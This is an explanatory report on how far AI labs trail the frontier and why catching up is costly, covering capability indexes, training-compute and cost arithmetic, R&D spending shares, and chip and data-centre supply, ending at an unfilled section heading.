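# Why frontier AI training is hard to replicate: compute, people and the record of attempts to catch up

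## What the frontier is and how to tell whether a lab has reached it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given date. In December 2026 the leading ones come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and other companies with very large budgets also build general-purpose models, but their best releases have usually trailed the leaders by some months.

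All of these are large language models, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text and output a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the function that determine how it responds. *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading models. The weights are enough to run a model, but they do not include the data or the procedure that produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

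### The stages of training

Training sets the model's parameters. It starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and other data and predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training program calculates which way to shift each parameter to improve them, then shifts it slightly. The average error is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, useful for forecasting the model's strength at the end of pretraining.

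In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as a programming problem with a known test, and a grader or a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. This stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

Pretraining loss does not measure any of that later improvement, which is large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, lists the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, the capability index in Kaplan's comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. A company that can pretrain as well as the leaders therefore has only part of what it needs to match them.

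The final training run is all the training that goes directly into the released model, including pretraining and the later stages. A developer can also reuse the pretraining from an earlier model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with further training after pretraining, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

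### Putting models on one scale

The frontier is the capability level of the best models available at a given date. It rises with each leading release, so a lab that takes a year to match today's best model will still be behind the leaders when it finishes. Measuring the gap requires a scale of capability.

Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) make poor scales over time, because they saturate: once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the test no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to join many benchmarks together. They give each model *m* one number for capability, C, and each benchmark *b* one number for difficulty, D, and another for slope, α. The predicted score is

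score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50%. If α(C − D) rises from 0 to 2, where α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, the score goes from 50% to 88%. An equal gain in capability, from 2 to 4, then adds only ten percentage points, to 98%, because the benchmark is saturating. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models and benchmarks that overlap with both. Google DeepMind, whose own models are in the ranking, paid for the work, though the code is public.

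The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applies this method to continuously updated data. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, measured by the time a human would need.

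Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem before answering. The earlier kind of model had improved by 6 points a year.

### From points to months

A lab's lag is the number of months between the date when any model first reached a capability level and the date when that lab reached it. For example, xAI's Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026 and scored 156.2 on ECI. The highest-scoring public model in Epoch AI's data at that point was Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, which is 6.3 points higher. The frontier gains 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month, so that gap is a lag of 5.4 months. Comparing dates directly gives a similar lag, since OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached Grok 4.6's level on 5 February, a little over six months earlier.

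Neither answer is exact. The 90% interval for Grok 4.6 runs from 154.5 to 158.3, a range the frontier takes more than three months to cover. Epoch AI also refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, which can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while in late October its score was 169. Scores from different months are therefore only roughly comparable.

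A lab's lag also grows while it waits to release its next model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It counts each open-weight model's lag from the day a public proprietary model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed.

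### The standings in December 2026

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined it at the top of the index. The Google score comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out six weeks before Argon's public release. The Meta and xAI rows use Epoch AI's data to 1 September and show the lag at release. The two open-weight rows use Raschka's calculation.

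| Developer | Model | Score | Lag | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | ECI 174 | none | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | ECI, about level with Fable 5.2 | none | November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | ECI 166 | about 6 weeks | October 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | ECI 156 | about 6 months | August 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | ECI 155 | about 6 months | August 2026 |
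| Moonshot AI (best Chinese open-weight model) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index 337 | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Amazon (best American open-weight model) | Ergo | Progress Index 323 | 177 days | 3 December 2026 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 on the Progress Index. ECI scores from different dates should not be subtracted to measure the gap between labs. Subtracting Meta's August score from Anthropic's November score gives a gap of 19 points, or about 16 months, but Meta had released a newer model, Muse Wonder, by October.

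### How the measure misleads

These figures cover only models that outsiders can use, and a lab normally has a model for some time before it sells it. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, two weeks before releasing it to the public. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale but kept Mythos 5.2, a version without the safeguards, for vetted groups. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Trailing labs have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one. For a newcomer that plans to match the best public model, though, the main risk is aiming too low, because that model's makers may already have passed its level.

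Scores can also rise without a matching rise in general ability. Developers know which public benchmarks count, and they can train on material that resembles the questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, ECI understates their distance from the frontier. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. This is the direction one would expect if developers trained for the public questions, but the comparison uses only about 110 scores, and the two groups of benchmarks test different skills, which may explain part of the difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) responded to the same problem in September by adding private test sets to its main index and giving them more weight.

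A single score per model also averages over different abilities, which can hide that a lab is at the frontier for one group of customers and months behind for another. Ho and colleagues say plainly that ability is not a single thing. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. Lee broke GPT-6 Astra's score down by field and found that it set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first on a benchmark they built from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but rate it as bad at software engineering.

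The top score also does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong gave six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, real tasks from the institute's office, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. Mantell and Stewart report that in an earlier round, the leading closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. This gap is wider than a lag of two or three months would suggest.

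### A test for having caught up

A lab has caught up when independent measurements place its released model level with the leaders, and it has kept up when its next models are level too. The measurements have to be independent because a developer can choose which of its results to publish. There should also be more than one, because indexes can rank the same models differently. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index, which would surprise anyone who had followed only ECI. "Level" has to allow for error in the scores, which on ECI is often two or three points either way. Gemini 4 Argon, three points below the leaders in October, is a borderline case.

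The requirement to stay at the frontier matters because a lab can come close to the best model with one release and then fall behind with later ones. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 on ECI, against 147.5 for the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-pro. In April 2026 Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.2, but by then OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6.

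## Budgeting the compute: the final training run and the experiments before it

A company that wants to match the leading models has to pay for the final training run and all the computing before it. The compute for the final run is easier to estimate, because it follows from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The usual rule for the size of a training run is

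training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication or an addition. A token is a word or word fragment, and D counts it again each time the model goes through it. Active parameters are the ones that the model uses to process a given token. In the simplest designs that is all of them. Many recent large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of parameters, so the active parameters can be a small fraction of the total.

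The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies a number by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. The rule leaves out part of the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, and that work grows with the length of the text. The rule also fits pretraining better than RL. In RL, the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, which adds about two operations per active parameter for each token written.

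For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 80 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25, or about 10^26 FLOP.

To convert this into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. At 40%, one chip completes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP take about 70 million H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the bill is about $175 million.

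The rental price is uncertain too. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put the same run at $105 million to $210 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that chip-hour prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

Utilisation makes a larger difference. The table shows the same 10^26 FLOP on the same 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour.

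| Utilisation | H100-hours | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 million | 29 days | $175 million |
| 25% | 112 million | 47 days | $280 million |
| 10% | 281 million | 117 days | $700 million |
| 5% | 562 million | 234 days | $1.4 billion |

A newcomer may not reach 40% utilization. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35%, partly because the Chinese companies in their study used H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links between chips. Their figures for RL are much lower but inconsistent, at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. RL uses chips poorly because the model spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time, and the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while it fetches the parameters from memory for each token.

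As a result, RL can account for a much larger share of the cost than of the FLOP. Suppose that pretraining uses 80% of the 10^26 FLOP and runs at 40% utilisation, while RL uses the other 20% and runs at 10%. Each stage then needs 56 million chip-hours, so RL accounts for half of the $280 million total.

The number format also affects the cost. Denain and Wu put a chip's peak speed about 1.5 times as high when it works with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the example run would then cost $115 million for the same number of operations. Even an exact FLOP count is therefore not enough to determine the cost of a run.

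### What Anthropic has disclosed about the size of its runs

Leading labs normally keep the size of their training runs secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

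The worked example is therefore about as large as the upper limit for most of the year's Claude models. At the prices above, and unless utilisation is very poor, a run of that size costs at most hundreds of millions of dollars, which many companies could afford.

The largest gap in the disclosure concerns the best models. "Most" allows for exceptions, which Anthropic did not name. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is compatible with higher totals for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 shares the top of the ECI ranking, so a newcomer trying to match the current frontier cannot assume that 10^26 FLOP will be enough. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as an illustrative total for Fable 5, which would cost about $525 million at 40% utilisation and $2.50 an hour.

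The statement also covers only models Anthropic has released. Kaplan's charts, published on the same day, include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's figure does not give the compute for these models. Nesov guesses that the company's next large pretraining run, which he expects in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the worked example.

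A model trained with relatively little compute can also depend on one that took more. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. If so, a company without a model like Mythos 5 could not reproduce Opus 4.8 with only the compute used to train it.

Finally, the figure describes only Anthropic, which, according to IT之家, believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data. A lab with less efficient methods would need more FLOP to train an equally capable model. McCandlish made the disclosure while arguing for a lower legal threshold. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. This gave the company a reason to stress how small its runs are. But it also expects the lower threshold to affect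 it more than most other developers, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

At least one outside estimate, Nesov's, had been too high. He had put the early Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or the output of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure he halved this to about 25,000 H100s and cut his estimate of the models' active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion.

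### The older forecast of billion-dollar runs

Before these figures came out, the best-known study of training costs was *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It covered 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4, from March 2023, was the most expensive, at $40 million. If the trend continued, the final run for the largest publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

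That date has almost arrived, and most of the year's Claude models seem to have cost far less. The difference is larger than it looks, because the worked example uses rental prices, which Cottier and colleagues found give costs about twice as high as their own method. The forecast could still be right, since it concerned the single most expensive model from any company, and the exceptions to Anthropic's statement, or models from other labs, may have come much closer to $1 billion. But the trend no longer gives a minimum price for a frontier model.

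The study is still useful for separating the cost of using chips from the cost of buying them. The $40 million for GPT-4 is an amortised cost, which covers the value the hardware lost during the run plus electricity. Buying the same hardware cost about $800 million. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose about 28% of their value in the first year, as newer chips offer better value. By their formula, a 29-day run uses up only 2.6% of the cluster's value. The run therefore costs a small part of the purchase price for a company that can rent a cluster for a month or use it for other work afterwards, but a company that buys a cluster for a single model has to pay the full price upfront.

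### Why the final run is the small part

Before a lab commits a large cluster to one training run, it tests the choices behind that run to reduce uncertainty. It trains small models with and without a proposed change, checks whether the gain persists as the models get larger, and drops most of the ideas. It also generates synthetic data (training text written by other models) and trains some models it never releases. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* said that promising experiments go up to the people who decide on the big runs.

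Each experiment can be cheap. Under the 6 × N × D rule, a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens needs a hundredth of the compute. For the worked example, that would be about 10^24 FLOP, or $1.75 million. But a hundred such tests cost as much as the final run, and a large lab has many teams with ideas to test.

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the R&D compute spending at three companies went to final training runs. For OpenAI in 2024, it started from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the cost of the research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would make the $1 billion half of the research compute bought in 2024 and bring total R&D compute to $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released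 between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the total.

Most of that was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price per GPU-hour ($1.50 to $3.00). The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. The total would be $130 million with all three values at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end, so GPT-4.5 alone could account for 3% to 24% of R&D compute spending. The two-year assumption matters less. With three years, OpenAI's share falls from about 10% to 8%, and if all the research compute belonged to 2024, it rises to 12%. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

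Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish accounts, which include their R&D compute spending. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took each released model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database and applied the cost formula 50,000 times, drawing new values for utilisation and price each time. They matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later, because a company pays for training before it releases the model.

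| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu warn that the error bars are wide. MiniMax, for example, also makes video models, and the cost of one of them, Hailuo 02, is largely a guess, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Excluding the Hailuo final runs lowers final training runs' share of that spending to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because the total still includes the Hailuo experiments.

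The twelve-month total for MiniMax may be too low. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts the company's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, which is consistent with that total only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total was higher and the share for final runs was below 22.6%. The Z.ai total is probably too low as well, because it covers only fees paid to outside suppliers of compute, and Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment.

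All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments usually run at lower utilisation than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to look for faults and chips sit idle between tests. If final runs take 10% of the spending but use the chips twice as efficiently, they account for 18% of the FLOP. None of these corrections brings the final runs to half of the total, so the finding that they are the smaller part is fairly strong, even though the individual percentages are weak.

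Epoch AI's shares imply that total R&D compute is 10 times the final run for OpenAI, 8 times for Z.ai and 4.4 times for MiniMax. These multiples replace an older estimate by Cottier and colleagues, who put the total compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, based mainly on models from 2020 to 2022. The two measures differ somewhat because Epoch AI counts all of a company's research, while Cottier and colleagues counted only the work towards one model. Epoch AI's broader measure is more relevant to a company that has to pay for everything. For the $175 million run, its multiples give R&D compute budgets of roughly $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion. This is a crude calculation, and the leaders spend much more.

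### Whole budgets, and the split between compute and staff

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. In principle, a fleet of that size could complete the run in the worked example in under two days.

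Anthropic has been growing faster from a smaller base. Its cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending would pay for more than fifty runs of $175 million. These totals overstate the cost of developing a model because they include the computing that serves customers, which a newcomer without customers does not need.

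A breakdown by Epoch AI separates the two for three companies, in millions of dollars. The percentages are shares of each company's expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
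| Other | included in staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Chinese figures come from published accounts. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections late in the year, and Epoch AI calls its estimates somewhat speculative. The estimates fit the other evidence, though. The two compute items add up to $6.8 billion, or 43% of OpenAI's reported $16 billion.

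R&D compute is the largest expense at all three companies. MiniMax spent three times as much on it as on staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much. At Anthropic the ratio is at least 1.4, and higher if much of the $2.9 billion went to "other" costs rather than staff. All three companies spent far more than they earned.

Compute is the largest expense, but it is of limited use alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and that compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

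rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If a company doubles its R&D compute and keeps its labour the same, it progresses about 37% faster. With ten times the compute, it progresses 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions that nobody has measured precisely, but in any model of this type, a company that buys only chips gets diminishing returns.

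In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced compute allocation as one of three regular measurements, along with how much of its R&D is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents, and included a snapshot from inside the company. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that compute allocation was included because it shows where a developer is concentrating its efforts and because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the numbers. For 2025, the press figures in the table imply that about 60% of its compute spending went on R&D and 40% on serving customers.

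Disclosures of this kind may still not show the cost of a final run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a detailed disclosure standard for AI companies, with separate categories for serving customers, safeguards, idle chips and several types of research. The standard is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it puts experiments, data generation and the training of stronger models in one category, "capabilities R&D". A company could follow it exactly without revealing how much it spent on experiments for each dollar of final training.

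### Whether a follower can skip the experiments

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that already knows should be able to catch up cheaply. At OpenAI's 2024 prices, the full programme would cost about $5 billion, of which the final runs would account for about $0.5 billion. A company that had to pay for the final runs and half of the other work would spend about $2.7 billion.

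Denain and Wu describe several ways knowledge reaches followers. Ideas spread through publications and rumours. Competitors can study how a model behaves and work out how its makers built it, or train their own model on its outputs. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a lab can then concentrate on the approach that succeeded elsewhere.

If this argument is right, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, which fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, which would be one way to reduce the research it had to do itself. Z.ai does not fit the prediction, because it was also behind the frontier but its share was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's.

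Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence is too weak to settle the question. With only three companies, one doubtful estimate can change the result, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Without its video models, MiniMax looks much like the other two. The companies also differ in ways other than their distance from the frontier. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, and the year measured for OpenAI included GPT-4.5, an unusually large training run.

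Timing could distort the Z.ai figure in particular. According to Epoch AI, the company spent $183 million of its $216 million in the second half of the period. If some of that paid for models that came out more than a quarter later, the total includes that spending but leaves out those models' final runs. Z.ai's true share would then be higher, and closer to what the argument implies.

Data from more companies would help, but the final run's share is also an imperfect test. If a follower saves on experiments and also trains a smaller final model, the share can stay the same. Z.ai's R&D compute cost about 4% of OpenAI's, which may reflect large savings from imitation, lower ambitions, or both. A high share could also come from a lab that tested too little and then spent heavily on a poor model. Measuring the saving directly would require comparing what two companies spent to reach the same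 capability.

The leaders act as if their results would help a follower. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That explanation supports one half of the argument, that knowing the results would save a competitor time and money. But because of the redactions, a follower cannot read the results and has to obtain them another way or run the experiments itself.

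A company that follows the leaders can learn only from work they have already finished. This may let it match an existing model for less than the original cost. To keep up with the next model, it needs results that nobody else has published or built into a product, and it has to pay the full cost of the experiments that produce them.

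## Getting chips and power in time

A company that can pay for the experiments and the final run still has to wait for the chips, and larger orders take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much a lab has to invest in compute before it needs to take each further step, and how long each step takes.

| Step | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
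| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months. Labs that need tens of thousands often buy them, and negotiation and delivery take about half a year. Buyers can install the chips in rented space. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) describes a growing reliance on colocation providers, which rent out space with the dense power supply and liquid cooling that AI chips need. A lab with hundreds of thousands of chips usually needs a new data centre. If the data centre draws more than about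 a gigawatt, the lab may also need a new power plant, and the largest American plants have taken two to six years to build.

As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI adds a year of waiting for every tenfold increase in compute. Individual projects can differ a lot from this estimate. xAI had its first cluster of 100,000 chips running in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years.

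### Prices and shortages in 2026

The worked example in the previous section used a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which belongs in the third row of the table. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has the capacity of about 2.5 H100s and draws about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server. About 40,000 of them would therefore match the cluster, and they would need 83 megawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion for 83 megawatts, which agrees with the table. The table's cost range for very large data centres now looks too low, since $38 billion is above its upper limit. The Information, a technology news site, reported in May that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had given an even higher figure of up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

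The first row has changed more. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a spring 2026 market report, found that half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity coming online before August or September. Renting, which Epoch AI had listed as almost immediate, could therefore take as long as buying. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

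By December the signs were mixed. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian news report, gives two indexes for the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 chip. One rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months and the other from $5.52 to $6.62. A B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100, so the worked example would now cost about $205 million to $275 million instead of $175 million. But The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some start-ups are quietly trying to rent out their servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, adds that Anthropic has handed back some chips. Parekh also reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, from $15.50 an hour to about $11, which is still above both indexes.

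A newcomer also cannot expect to rent 100,000 H100s for only the 29 days the run takes. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs rent clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts or more on contracts of four to five years. At $2.50 per H100-hour, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.2 billion a year, or $11 billion over five years. Some smaller labs have agreed to pay more than 20% in advance, which here would be over $2 billion. A lab that wants only one model would waste almost all of this money, as it would if it bought the cluster.

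### Why chips are not interchangeable

A company could try to collect the same total from several smaller rentals, but the total would then be a poor guide to what it could train. A large model has to run on many chips at once, and they constantly exchange results. Each layer of the model needs the output of the one before. When several chips share a layer, each computes a part, and they have to combine the parts before the next layer can start. If the links between the chips are slow, they spend much of their time waiting.

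A scale-up system is a group of chips linked fast enough to work almost like one large chip. A slower network joins many of these groups into a cluster. In the usual H100 server, the group has eight chips, and each can send data to the others about nine times as fast as to a chip in another server. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems join 72 chips in one rack.

The size of the group matters because a large model may not fit in a small group's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a server of eight has 640. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes if each needs one byte. The model would have to be spread over five such servers, even before counting the memory it needs while running. A GB300 rack has about 20,000 gigabytes, so the whole model fits inside one fast group.

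The penalty for using small servers depends on the stage of training. It is smaller in pretraining, because the chips can process many pieces of text at once and work on some while data for others is in transit. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still be the best value for training, whereas large mixture-of-experts models run best on systems like the NVL72. The penalty is larger in RL, because slow links delay every token the model generates in its attempts. RL accounted for half of the bill in the earlier two-stage example, so a buyer with the wrong servers could lose a lot at that stage.

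The standard unit of compute does not capture this difference. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit operations alone, ignoring memory and links. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

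American companies can order the large scale-up systems if they can pay and are willing to wait. US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's. Some had rented them remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia, but new restrictions in autumn 2026 cut off much of that access. Sizov quotes an estimate from the head of General Compute, a cloud company, that perhaps one gigawatt of capacity will return to the market as a result. Huawei makes its own scale-up systems, but it is unclear how many it can produce. A Chinese lab can therefore own many H100-equivalents and still lack the hardware to train and run the largest models efficiently.

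### Who used the world's compute at the end of 2025

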